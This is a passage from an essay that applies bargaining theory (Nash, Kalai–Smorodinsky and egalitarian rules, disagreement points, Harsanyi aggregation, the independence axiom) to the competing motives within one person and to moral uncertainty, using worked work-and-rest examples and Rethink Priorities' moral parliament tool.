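The 2025 version allows groups to affect each other, so efficient agreements are no longer guaranteed. In one example, three countries each choose how much to spend on reducing pollution, and every reduction benefits all three. When the countries are identical, full cooperation gives each a payoff of about 3.46. A country that withdraws can expect the other two to keep cooperating, because they get 2.89 each that way and only 2.67 if everyone acts alone. The country that withdraws gets 3.50, because it still benefits from their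 reductions. Each country would therefore rather be the one that withdraws, and the full agreement collapses even though it has the largest total payoff.

Parts of a person might have a similar problem with something they all need, such as the person's health. If the work and rest parts would keep up an exercise routine by themselves, the company part could refuse to give up any evenings for it. This requires each part to control some of the person's time, as the resource shares did. If the parts have no separate control, they can't withhold contributions or form alliances. Vohra and Ray's theory therefore applies to an agent only if we can specify what each group of parts could make the body do. For three parts, we would have to specify this for each of the three pairs as well as for each single part.

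## Whether the bargain leaves one consistent agent

Once the parts, the bargaining rule and the disagreement point are fixed, the choices of a person who acts on the resulting settlement may or may not fit together as those of a single agent with its own goals.

The usual test is whether the person is an *expected-utility maximiser*, an agent that ranks options by the probability-weighted average of one utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent is one if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* lists them as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and describes the first three as relatively uncontroversial. *Independence* requires that an agent that prefers L to M also prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N at the same odds, whatever N is.

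### A weighted sum of the parts

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about what such an agent must maximise if it also respects the preferences of several parties. If the whole agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the parties are, its utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. Peitler and Schlag give their own proof because Harsanyi's contained a mistake.

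The work-and-rest example shows how the proof goes. Both parts are indifferent between these two gambles:

- a 10/13 chance of a day with breaks and a 3/13 chance of dithering;
- an 8/13 chance of full work and a 5/13 chance of full rest.

Each gamble is worth about 6.15 to the work part and 2.31 to the rest part, so both parts are indifferent between the gambles, and the whole agent must be too. If *U* is the agent's utility and dithering is worth 0, then 10*U*(breaks) = 8*U*(work) + 5*U*(rest). If we write *U*(work) as 10*a* and *U*(rest) as 6*b*, then *U*(breaks) is 8*a* + 3*b*. The agent therefore values every option at *aw* + *br*, where *w* and *r* are again the two parts' utilities. If the agent also prefers any option that one part likes better and the other doesn't mind, *a* and *b* must both be positive. The theorem does not determine their values any further.

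Ngo thinks a single expected-utility maximiser is too inflexible a form for a coalition. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they want to merge into one such agent. If the merged agent gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all the cake. With equal weights, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to hand Alice's share to Bob. They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever lost the toss would have a strong reason to back out. Ngo's underlying complaint is that once the two have merged, nothing protects Alice's interests and Bob's separately.

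One reader replied that this underrates how relaxed someone with truly linear preferences would be. Suppose a full day's baking makes three cakes for whichever of the two is easier to bake for that day, or two cakes for the other, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. If they split the baking time equally, each gets 1.25 cakes a day on average. If all the time goes to the easier one, each gets 1.5. An agent that weights them equally would give all the time to the easier one, so both should be glad to join it. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers, but objected that the arrangement would give each of them a strong reason to deceive the other during the bargaining, and that anyone who learned they would never get cake again would want to leave.

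Another reader defended weighted sums more generally. Two agents that merge should end up on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise both could do better. Because the feasible set is convex, every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. We can draw a straight line that touches the set at that point and leaves the whole set on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights. So bargaining determines the weights, and the merged agent maximises the sum. Where the frontier is flat, several points maximise the same sum, so the agents also need a coin flip to choose between them.

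The work-and-rest case needs the coin under two of the three rules. With dithering as the disagreement point, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (6.15, 3.69) and the egalitarian outcome is (4.36, 4.36). Both maximise 3*w* + 8*r*, and so do full rest and a day with breaks, which each score 48. The two rules therefore give the parts the same relative weights and differ only in the coin's odds, with full rest coming up 23% of the time under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 45% under the egalitarian rule. The Nash outcome, (8, 3), maximises the same sum without a coin. Because it is at a corner, it also maximises the weighted sum for any ratio of *w*'s weight to *r*'s between 3:8 and 3:2.

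According to this defence, the parts would toss the coin once, to choose which expected-utility maximiser to become. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they could, with probability 10/13, create an agent that maximises 3.1*w* + 8*r*, and otherwise create one that maximises 2.9*w* + 8*r*. The first would take breaks every day for the rest of the person's life, and the second would never work again. Both agents would be consistent, but it is hard to imagine the losing part honouring the result. Tossing a coin every morning gives the same averages and is easier to accept. But an agent that maximises 3*w* + 8*r* has no reason to toss the coin, because it is indifferent between doing so and taking breaks every day.

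When two options tie, a small change in value can also completely change the choice of an agent that maximizes a weighted sum. The agent with weights of 3 and 8 would stop taking full days of rest if a day with breaks became worth 8.1 to the work part instead of 8, and would rest every day if it became worth 7.9. If the parts bargained again by the egalitarian rule after the change to 8.1, full rest would rise only from 45% of days to 46%. The reader who defended weighted sums expected realistic frontiers to be curved, in which case these jumps would not occur.

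### Bargaining once or every morning

The defence works only if the parts bargain once, over all the choices they expect to face, and the person then keeps to the resulting weights. If the parts bargain again at each choice, the weights change with the options, and the person can end up wasting something that both parts want.

Suppose that breaks are impossible on half of all days. On those days the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (5, 3), an even mixture of full work and full rest, and giving the rest part another unit would take 1.67 from the work part. On the other days the rule gives (6.15, 3.69), and another unit for the rest part would take 2.67 from the work part. The person could therefore stop taking full rest on days when breaks are possible and take a little more on days when they aren't. For every pair of days, one of each kind, the work part would gain 0.69 and the rest part would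 lose nothing. An agent with fixed weights can't make this mistake, because it would shift rest to the days when rest takes less from the work part. The Nash rule avoids the mistake here because its outcome is at a corner, but it led Jenny to an equally wasteful result when her moral theories bargained separately over killing and over charity.

Bargaining afresh also conflicts with independence. On a day without breaks, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule select a coin toss between full work and full rest over either one for certain. If we read this as the whole person's preference, the person prefers the toss to full work. Full work is the same as a toss with full work on both sides, so the two tosses differ only on the side where one gives full rest and the other gives full work. By independence, the person must then prefer full rest to full work. But the person also prefers the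 toss to full rest, so by the same reasoning they must prefer full work to full rest, which is a contradiction.

Peitler and Schlag use this argument to prove a general result. They imagine an arbitrator who combines everyone's preferences into one ranking and then picks the top option. Their rationality condition is that this ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They call a ranking consistent with a bargaining rule if its top options are exactly the ones the rule selects. They prove that no way of combining preferences meets this condition and is also consistent with either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They describe the result as well known and trace it to work by Peter Diamond in 1965.

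The word "exactly" makes this result compatible with the claim that every efficient settlement maximises some weighted sum. On the day without breaks, the coin toss, full work and full rest all maximise 3*w* + 5*r*, at 30. Maximising that sum therefore allows the toss but gives no reason to toss a coin instead of working, which Peitler and Schlag consider insufficient. Their result rules out a single expected-utility ranking that accounts for everything the bargain selects and rejects, but an agent can still break ties in whatever way the parts agreed. The problem also doesn't arise in every decision, since the Nash outcome is the only one that maximises *w* + *r* when breaks are possible.

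### Giving up the rule or giving up the axiom

Peitler and Schlag keep the axioms and replace the bargaining rules. They propose considering only the options that are at least as good for everyone as disagreement. Among these, each party's utility is set at 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best, and the option with the highest total is chosen. In the work-and-rest case, the total is *w*/10 + *r*/6. A day with breaks scores 1.3, while full work and full rest score 1 each, so the person takes breaks every day.

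The ranking is rational for any one list of options, but it can change when the list does. If a marathon day worth 16 to the work part became possible, the sum would be *w*/16 + *r*/6, and the marathon, full rest and a day with breaks would all score 1. Peitler and Schlag argue that this dependence on the list can be reasonable. They borrow an example from Amartya Sen, in which someone politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. For policymakers who need to be consistent over time, they offer another version. It sets the scale by all the options possible in the setting, whether or not they are available now, so someone has to decide which options count as possible.

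Peitler and Schlag also apply their method to one person whose successive selves disagree, treating each self as a part. Suppose that today's self values tomorrow's pleasure half as much as today's, and tomorrow's self doesn't care about past pleasures. If pleasure is proportional to consumption, adding up the two selves' scaled utilities counts tomorrow one and a half times as much as today, because both selves care about tomorrow and only one cares about today. The person should then save more than today's self would like. This result depends on the assumption that people don't care about their past, as they acknowledge.

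Garrabrant instead rejects independence. His example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who have to choose a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job he would love in California. The couple agree to go to California if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan already benefits Bob so much. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference between Atlanta and Boston.

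Garrabrant gives no numbers, but some simple ones show that the Nash rule behaves in this way. Let the cities be worth the following, with 0 for each of them if they can't agree:

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

Without California, the Nash rule picks Boston, which has a product of 10 against Atlanta's 6. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice and Bob averages of 2.2 and 8.4, with a product of 18.48, while falling back on Boston gives them 2 and 9, with a product of 18, so the rule picks Atlanta as the fallback. When Atlanta replaces Boston, Alice gains 1 unit and Bob loses 3. At the Boston outcome, the rule's local weights make a unit for Alice equal to 2.5 units for Bob, so her gain doesn't make up for his loss. Under the plan that includes California and falls back on Atlanta, Bob's average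 is so much higher that a unit for Alice equals 3.8 of his, and her gain outweighs his loss.

The standard warning to people who violate an axiom is that someone could exploit them. Here, the exploiter would wait until the job fell through and then charge the couple a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse to switch, and so keep the penny, because they follow the plan they made before they knew about the job. He thinks it makes sense for one person to treat their different kinds of preference the same way.

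One of Garrabrant's readers objected that Bob would still rather live in Boston, and that his promise has only changed the options to "Boston with Alice upset" and "Atlanta with Alice content". The same reader suggested that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which would leave both better off. Garrabrant agreed that they should do this if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he had chosen a decision too big for compensation to work well. Another objection was that we could keep the axiom by letting the couple's utility depend on whether Bob got the offer, so that Atlanta after a lost chance of California counts as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. This restores consistency, but it makes the axiom almost empty, since we can describe nearly any pattern of choices in this way.

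Once the couple have made their plan, they act exactly like an expected-utility maximiser that counts Alice's units 3.8 times as much as Bob's, and such an agent never violates independence. They violate it only in the sense that they would have agreed to a different plan if California had never been a possibility. Someone who bargains once and sticks to the result therefore violates independence only when bargaining, while someone who bargains every morning keeps violating it. If the couple bargained again after the job fell through, they would move to Boston, and Alice would learn not to trust plans that depended on Bob's generosity.

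Garrabrant's fairness case is also separate from the usual reason for doubting independence. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, which defends the axiom, the standard objection is that the axiom conflicts with some seemingly rational preferences, named after Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg. Those preferences concern one person's attitude to certainty and to unknown odds, so someone could find them irrational and still agree with Garrabrant about fairness between parts.

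### What the parts can find out about each other

So far, we have assumed that the parts know each other's utilities. Ngo points out that, in general, the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent may lie.

Under a weighted sum, a part can gain simply by exaggerating. If the person maximises *w* + *r*, the rest part can multiply all its numbers by ten and get full rest every day. Scaling up doesn't change the result under the Nash rule, but a part can still gain by lying about how its options compare. If the rest part claims that a day with breaks is worth only 2 to it, when the truth is 3, the Nash rule picks full rest on a quarter of days and breaks on the others. The rest part then gets a true utility of 3.75, instead of the 3 it would have got by being honest.

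Lies about the disagreement point are harder to deal with. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, study two bargainers who know what every agreement is worth to both of them and that some agreement would be better for both than none. Each bargainer's only secret is how bad disagreement would be for them. In one example, two people must decide who gets a dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If one is risk-neutral, the other values money at its square root, and both know this, the Nash rule gives the risk-averse one the dollar with a probability of 62.5%, because that person values a certain 25 cents as much as an even chance of the dollar. But if attitudes to risk are secret, and both people are known to prefer an even lottery to disagreement, any procedure that treats them alike and never ends in disagreement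 must give each an even chance of the dollar.

The reason is simplest when the two secrets are unrelated. An efficient procedure never ends in disagreement, so a bargainer's disagreement payoff affects the result only through what they claim it to be, and whatever their true payoff, they would make the claim that led to the best terms. Van Damme and Lang prove that the result of efficient bargaining also can't depend on the true disagreement payoffs when they are correlated, provided that every combination of them is possible and either the Pareto frontier is straight or one bargainer has at most two possible payoffs. They see this as a limit on the familiar advice that a better alternative to a deal makes you a stronger negotiator.

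When the bargainers are parts of a person, this undermines much of the work of choosing a disagreement point. Suppose that only the rest part knows whether a stalled day is worth 0 or 2 to it. Under the Nash rule, a value of 2 instead of 0 would raise its agreed utility from 3 to 4. The rest part would therefore always claim 2, and a sensible work part would ignore the claim.

The rest part's claim becomes believable only if making it risks a loss. Suppose that whenever the rest part claims that stalling is worth 2 to it, it gets the better terms on three-quarters of days, and the person really stalls on the other quarter. If stalling is actually worth 0 to it, the claim brings 0.75 × 4, or 3, which is no better than honesty. If stalling is worth 2, the claim brings 3.5. So the settlement can reflect what stalling is really worth to the rest part if the person sometimes does stall. Van Damme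 and Lang note that even a small chance of disagreement makes this possible to some extent, but they don't find it satisfactory, because the bargainers would want to renegotiate as soon as they saw that they were about to waste a day.

Efficient bargaining can still respond to the disagreement payoffs in some cases with three or more bargainers, or when the frontier bends and both bargainers have at least three possible payoffs. It can also do so when some combinations of disagreement payoffs are impossible. For example, if two bargainers know that exactly one of them has a good alternative, and both claim to have one, then one of them is lying, and the procedure can punish the lie with disagreement. Parts that share a body might be in this position. If a slow morning is painful for the work part whenever it is pleasant for the rest part, then each can tell from its own experience what the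 morning is like for the other.

### Agreeing on a way to decide

Ngo proposes that the parts address dishonesty by choosing a decision procedure in which each does best by being honest. The best-known example is dividing a cake by having one child cut and the other choose. Other simple procedures are to put each part in charge of one kind of decision, pick a part at random to decide, hold votes, or let one part choose which other part to delegate to.

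Cutting and choosing would work for a day in which the person gets twice as much done per hour in the morning as in the afternoon. If the rest part cuts and doesn't mind when it rests, it divides the day at noon, and the work part takes the morning, which contains two-thirds of the day's possible output. If the work part cuts, it divides the day three-quarters of the way through the morning, so that both pieces are equally productive. The rest part then takes the later piece, which is 62.5% of the hours. Both divisions are efficient, and neither part has to believe anything the other says. But each part does better when the other cuts, so they still have to bargain over who cuts.

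A procedure like this unifies the agent less than a weighted sum does. Ngo concedes that the parts have beliefs and goals but the procedure has none, since it only turns what the parts do into a decision. He hopes a more elaborate procedure would do better. In his sketch, the parts settle what to expect by betting in a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on which goals to judge plans by. We could then treat the market's prices as the agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. His preferred voting method draws one ballot at random, which encourages parts with different favourites to agree on a compromise and vote for it together. It also encourages them to start from extreme positions so that they have more to concede. He presents all of this as a conjecture.

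### Parts that expect different things

So far, the work and rest parts have disagreed only about what they want. If they also disagree about what will happen, even a settlement with fixed initial weights no longer looks like the choice of a single expected-utility maximiser.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a condition that any Pareto optimal plan must satisfy when a machine serves two people with different beliefs, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the idea further. If everyone has the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies and the weights on their utilities stay fixed. If their beliefs differ, weight should shift towards the parties whose beliefs better fit what the machine observes.

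Suppose the work part thinks there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will be quiet, and the rest part thinks the chance is 40%. They start with equal weights, so if they agreed on the chance, the person would maximise *w* + *r* and take breaks. To find an efficient plan, we add the two parts' expected utilities, each calculated from that part's own beliefs. The work part's utility on a quiet day is therefore weighted by 0.9 and the rest part's by 0.4, while on a noisy day the weights are 0.1 and 0.6. The total is highest with full work if the day is quiet and full rest if it is noisy. The work part expects 9 from this plan and the rest part expects 3.6, so both expect to do better than with a day with breaks, which would give them 8 and 3.

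The parts can't both be right to expect a gain from this bet. Because (8, 3) is on the Pareto frontier, no single probability of a quiet day makes the plan better than (8, 3) for both of them. If the true chance is 65%, the plan is worth (6.5, 2.1), which is worse for both. Peitler and Schlag cite a more general form of this result, which Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s. When people disagree about both probabilities and values, a group can't in general respect their unanimous preferences and also maximise expected utility with one set of beliefs.

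Ngo reads Critch's result as support for his prediction markets, since a part that predicts well would gain power in either case. But good predictions are no evidence of good aims. If the rest part is the better forecaster, the person will rest more and more, and the work part, having lost its influence, will have little reason to keep honouring the bet. Parts that share one set of memories may also struggle to keep disagreeing about facts, and without disagreement they have nothing to bet on.

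### The rival sum for moral theories

For moral uncertainty, the main alternative to bargaining is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means ranking options by the average value that moral theories give them, weighted by the agent's confidence in each theory. This ranking satisfies independence, but unlike the Nash rule, it needs the theories' values to be on a common scale.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare maximising expected choiceworthiness with the weighted Nash rule by considering James, who has money to give to charity. One moral theory strongly favours relieving poverty and another strongly favours helping animals. Many people in his position want to divide the money. If each theory values its cause in proportion to the money spent, maximising expected choiceworthiness means that James should give everything to one cause, unless the two causes tie, in which case every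 division is equally good. Under the weighted Nash rule, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, he should divide the money in proportion to his confidence in each theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against bargaining, though it looks like a point in its favour. The rule depends only on each theory's average utility, so it ranks dividing the money no higher than drawing lots and giving the whole sum to the winner. They doubt that people who want James to divide the money would be just as happy with a lottery. If they are right, the rule recommends the popular answer for a reason that people who favour that answer don't share. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who give the wish to divide much more weight, claim that their own bargaining approach has several advantages over the best alternatives.

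Bargaining does better when the stakes are enormous according to a very unlikely theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them in case they can. If the disagreement point were each theory's worst outcome and she had only two causes to choose from, the Nash rule would limit the insects' share of her resources to her confidence that they matter. With a different disagreement point, the insects could still get everything, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure that Heiyau is making a mistake.

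In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured expected choiceworthiness, at least in a version that puts theories on a common scale by giving their values the same spread. Their main reasons were James's lottery and the way the Nash rule's advice depends on how we group decisions. They named Heiyau's problem as the most plausible reason to disagree. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they leave open which approach is better. They tested only the weighted Nash rule, so neither conclusion applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule.

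A fixed sum for work and rest needs only one number, the rate at which a unit for one part counts against a unit for the other. There are no degrees of confidence or common scale from which to derive that rate, but a single bargain over the days ahead can set it.

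## How much the choices change what the agent does

We apply the three rules to the work-and-rest example, using four of the disagreement points considered so far. The table gives the share of days on which the person rests completely. On all other days they work with breaks.

| Disagreement point | Utilities | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dithering | (0, 0) | 0% | 23% | 45% |
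| Coin toss, or half the days each | (5, 3) | 19% | 19% | 27% |
| Stalling | (0, 2) | 33% | 40% | 64% |
| Habit of resting | (0, 6) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With stalling, the rest part gets 2 without a deal, so the most the work part can get is the value of *w* where the frontier falls to *r* = 2. Solving 15 − 3*w*/2 = 2 gives *w* = 8.67. The rest part can get at most 6, so the largest possible gains are 8.67 for the work part and 4 for the rest part. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises *w*/8.67 and (*r* − 2)/4, so it picks the point where the line *r* = 2 + 0.46*w* meets the frontier, which is *r* = 6 − 3*w*/8 there. That point is about (4.78, 4.21), and it gives each part 55% of its largest possible gain. A day with breaks is worth 8 to the work part, so an average of 4.78 means breaks on 60% of days and full rest on 40%.

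### Which choice matters more

The effect of changing the bargaining rule depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens when the parts disagree. If the person dithers, replacing the Nash rule with the egalitarian rule raises the share of days spent fully resting from 0% to 45%. This cuts the work part's utility by 45% and raises the rest part's by 45%. The same change of rule adds less than nine percentage points to the share of full-rest days if a coin toss settles disagreements, and nothing if the person rests by habit.

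The bargaining rules differ most when disagreement is bad for both parts, because there is then more to divide. The coin toss leaves less to divide, because it excludes every outcome with full rest on more than 37.5% of days.

With the rule fixed and the habit excluded, changing the disagreement point varies full rest by 33 percentage points under the Nash rule, 21 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 36 under the egalitarian rule. These ranges are comparable to the effect of changing the rule. When the habit is included, the disagreement point can change the outcome more than the rule can. With the habit as the disagreement point, the person stays at full rest every day under every rule, but no rule produces that result when the disagreement point is dithering.

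The Nash and egalitarian rules also respond differently to changes in the disagreement point. On the stretch of the frontier between full rest and breaks, giving the rest part one more unit at the disagreement point adds 17 percentage points of full rest under the Nash rule and 9 under the egalitarian rule. Giving the work part one more unit removes 6 points under the Nash rule and 9 under the egalitarian rule. So someone who uses the Nash rule has to be especially careful about how much the rest part gets at the disagreement point.

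### What a default does to each part's share

As the habit of resting shows, the parts never bargain their way out of an efficient default. They also stay close to a default that wastes only a little. Suppose the person's habit is to rest completely on 80% of days and work straight through on the others, which gives (2, 4.8). Both parts gain if the person instead takes breaks on between 25% and 40% of days and rests completely on the others. After bargaining, the person no longer works straight through on any day, but still rests completely on 68% of days under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules and 71% under the egalitarian rule.

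A part gains leverage when it is fairly content without a deal, as the rest part is under stalling. If the person takes breaks every day, the rest part gains 3 over dithering but only 1 over stalling. Moving a tenth of the days to full rest raises the rest part's gain by 0.3 and lowers the work part's gain by 0.8, or 10%. When dithering is the default, the rest part's gain rises by 10%, so the move doesn't raise the product of the two gains, which the Nash rule maximizes. When stalling is the default, the rest part's gain rises by 30%, and the move raises the product.

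By the same arithmetic, a part that finds disagreement very unpleasant gets less of what it wants. Suppose dithering is worth −4 to the work part, perhaps because it hates wasted days, and still 0 to the rest part. Full rest rises from 0% to 25% of days under the Nash rule, from 23% to 33% under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and from 45% to 82% under the egalitarian rule. The egalitarian rule prescribes full rest every day when dithering is worth −6 to the work part, and the Nash rule does so at −16. At −16, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still prescribes breaks on almost half of days.

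By this reasoning, the more a person's work part dreads a wasted day, the less work the person should do. That makes sense for a trader who is desperate to reach a deal, but it is odd as advice to one person.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an exact condition for when this effect hands the whole decision to one side. If the person can only work all day or rest all day, it says that the weighted Nash rule prescribes rest every day when

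*p*₂/*p*₁ ≥ 10/(−*d*₁) × (6 − *d*₂)/6,

where *p*₁ and *d*₁ are the work part's weight and its disagreement utility, which must be below zero, and *p*₂ and *d*₂ are the rest part's. With equal weights and *d*₂ = 0, the threshold is −10. If the work part has a weight of 0.99, the threshold is −990, which is why a disagreement utility of −1,000 was enough to take away all its influence in the earlier example.

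Such takeovers are harder when a compromise is available. If the person can also work with breaks, the thresholds fall to −16 with equal weights and about −1,580 with a weight of 0.99. With that weight and a disagreement utility of −1,000, the person would rest completely on only 27% of days. So a disagreement point that looks disastrous when the only options are two extremes may do moderate damage when there is also an option between them.

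### A moral parliament in practice

Some of these patterns have appeared in an online version of Bostrom's moral parliament built by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The delegates represent moral worldviews, and the parliament divides a budget among hypothetical charitable projects using a method the user selects, such as Nash bargaining.

At the tool's disagreement point, each worldview spends its own share of the budget as it likes. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to the tool, defends this as a plausible model of a group whose members can spend without agreeing. It concedes that the assumption suits an individual less well, and mentions paralysis by indecision as an alternative. It also reports that bargains in the tool "happen somewhat rarely".

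In one test, Rethink Priorities modelled a parliament roughly on a 2019 survey of people in the effective altruism movement and gave it nine projects to choose from. Nash bargaining led to very similar spending to a method in which the worldviews spend their own shares without bargaining, so the disagreement point determined nearly all of the Nash result and the bargaining rule changed little. Other methods, such as ranked-choice voting, gave very different results.

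*Metanormative Methods* offers a rule of thumb that helps to explain why. Two worldviews will rarely compromise on a project unless each thinks it at least half as good as its own favourite. Suppose each controls $100 and sees no value in the other's favourite. Each can spend its $100 on its own favourite, or they can pool their money and spend $200 on the compromise. Each gains from pooling only if it thinks the compromise does more than half as much good per dollar as its favourite.

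The work and rest parts are at this limit. A day with breaks is worth 80% of the work part's favourite day but exactly half of the rest part's. If each part starts with half of the days, taking breaks every day gives the rest part no gain. The parts can still reach a deal by combining breaks with some full rest, which explains the 19% in the table. With equal shares, some mixture benefits both parts whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100, so the rule of thumb is too strict for parts that can mix their options.

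It is also too strict when the parts' favourite options cancel each other out, as fertility treatment and contraception do in Jane's case. In Rethink Priorities' example, supporters of gun rights and of gun control both do better by giving the money to Oxfam, even if neither side rates Oxfam very highly.

Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements* credits the tool to Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller. Shiller, a philosophy researcher at the organisation, wrote in forum comments (*All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*) that implementing Nash bargaining left him with the impression that the results are very sensitive to the default, that true bargains can be rare with plausible defaults, and that anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate power. For example, if the default is that humanity has no future, it is hard to strike a bargain with people who think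 it is wrong to create new people. If the default is that things continue as they are, anyone who likes the present situation can oppose large changes.

Shiller says that when the default was for each worldview to spend its own share of the budget, each often had projects that suited it so well that everyone preferred the default to any adjustment. Using a neutral zero as the default instead would produce compromises, if someone could define it, but many of the bargainers would have preferred their own share of the money to those compromises.

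In the earlier variant, the person can also split a day between work and rest, for (5, 4.5). If each part controls half of every day, that split is the default, and there is nothing to negotiate because it is already on the frontier. If dithering is the default, all three rules leave one part worse off than the split would. The Nash rule gives (7, 3.5) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the rest part 3.82, so under either rule the rest part gets less than 4.5. The egalitarian rule gives both parts 4.62, which is less than the work part's 5.

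#### A default that reverses the choice

Shiller's numerical example suggests that the defaults can matter a good deal, though a reader who goes by MinusGix told Shiller they probably wouldn't matter too much. In the example, one worldview gives weight to everyone's suffering, and the other only to what happens locally. They have to choose between options A and B. The table lists each worldview's gain from each option, with the first worldview's gain first.

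| Default | Gains from A | Gains from B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 10) | (4, 6) | 20 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | (10,004, 8) | 120,024 | 80,032 |

The Nash rule picks B when gains are measured from the status quo and A when they are measured from the worst outcome. The first worldview gains so much from avoiding the worst outcome that the extra 2 it gets from B is only a small fraction of its total gain, while the second worldview's gain is 50% larger under A than under B. The worldview that cares most about avoiding a catastrophe therefore loses influence over every other question.

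The reversal doesn't depend on the huge numbers in the example. If the default were just 1 unit worse than the status quo for the first worldview, and no worse for the second, both products would be 30. Any further drop in the default's value for the first worldview would favour A.

In this case, the disagreement point matters far more than the rule, and the reversal occurs under all three rules. If the worldviews can also agree on a lottery and the disagreement point is the status quo, the Nash rule gives B a 75% chance and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 56%. The egalitarian rule, if we assume a common scale, picks B outright because the smaller of the two worldviews' gains is 4 under B and 2 under A. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome, the Nash and egalitarian rules pick A, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A a chance of more than 99.9%.

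#### How little has been published

Few published calculations vary the bargaining rule or the disagreement point, and most of those that do use small invented cases. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' flooded mineshafts example, the Nash outcome is the same under two very different disagreement points. In Abdullah's example, a grant goes to a different recipient when including a worse option lowers the anti-utopia point. In Narahari's example of dividing 30 million rupees, changing the rule moves only 1.5 million from one player to the other. None of these examples varies both the rule and the disagreement point.

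The moral parliament is the most realistic of these exercises, but its projects are hypothetical and its designers often struggled to agree on which numbers to use. Its test also compares bargaining with no bargaining rather than comparing different bargaining rules. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares adding utilities with multiplying them. It notes that researchers usually add them, often without reflecting on the choice, and finds little if any earlier empirical work.

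All this supports the claim that the default *can* reverse a decision. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it is even weaker evidence of how much the choice of rule or default would matter for a real person's competing motives.

### When the choices hardly matter

In some problems, different choices lead to the same behaviour. The simplest are symmetric problems, where swapping the two parts changes neither the feasible set nor the disagreement point. With equal weights, all three rules then select the efficient outcome that gives both parts the same utility. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, the options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). All three rules select (0.7, 0.7), whether the disagreement point is (0, 0) or a fair coin toss between the other two options, worth (0.5, 0.5).

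A straight frontier also removes some of the differences between the rules. If the person can't take breaks, the frontier is a straight line from full rest to full work. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules then both prescribe full rest on 50% of days if the disagreement point is dithering, 50% if it is the coin toss and 67% if it is stalling. They agree because neither depends on the units of utility, and with suitable units the outcomes that both parts prefer to the disagreement point form a symmetric triangle. The egalitarian rule, which does depend on the units, prescribes 63%, 50% and 75%.

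When there are only two options to mix, the Nash rule gives the same result whether the default is dithering or the coin toss. This holds even when the parts have different weights, provided that the weights also set the odds of the toss. Dithering here has the same value as the anti-utopia point, from which the weighted Nash rule selects the random-dictator point. The coin toss is the random-dictator point, and because it is already on the frontier, the rule leaves it unchanged. Choosing stalling or a habit as the default does change the result.

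Greaves and Cotton-Barratt extend the result to other disagreement points. We lengthen the straight frontier in both directions until it reaches each part's disagreement utility, then find the random-dictator point of this longer line. The Nash outcome is the available point closest to it. If dithering is worth (−4, 0), for example, the longer line runs from (−4, 8.4) to (10, 0). With equal weights, the random-dictator point is halfway along, at (3, 4.2), so the person rests completely on 70% of days. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives 58%, because it depends only on the gains available on the original frontier. So with equal weights, the two rules are sure to agree on a straight frontier if disagreement is no worse for either part than the other part's favourite day, but otherwise they may differ.

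When both parts like a compromise, the Nash rule can choose it across a range of weights and defaults. With a default of (0, 0), the rule chooses Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's compromise for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, it still chooses the compromise every time if, without a deal, the first part would get nothing and the second would get up to 0.4.

The day with breaks is a less secure compromise, because the rest part values it at only half of a full day of rest. Suppose the person finds a better way to take breaks, so that such a day is worth 4 to the rest part instead of 3, and still 8 to the work part. Full rest then takes up the following shares of days:

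| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dithering (0, 0) | 0% | 12% | 40% |
| Coin toss (5, 3) | 0% | 8% | 20% |
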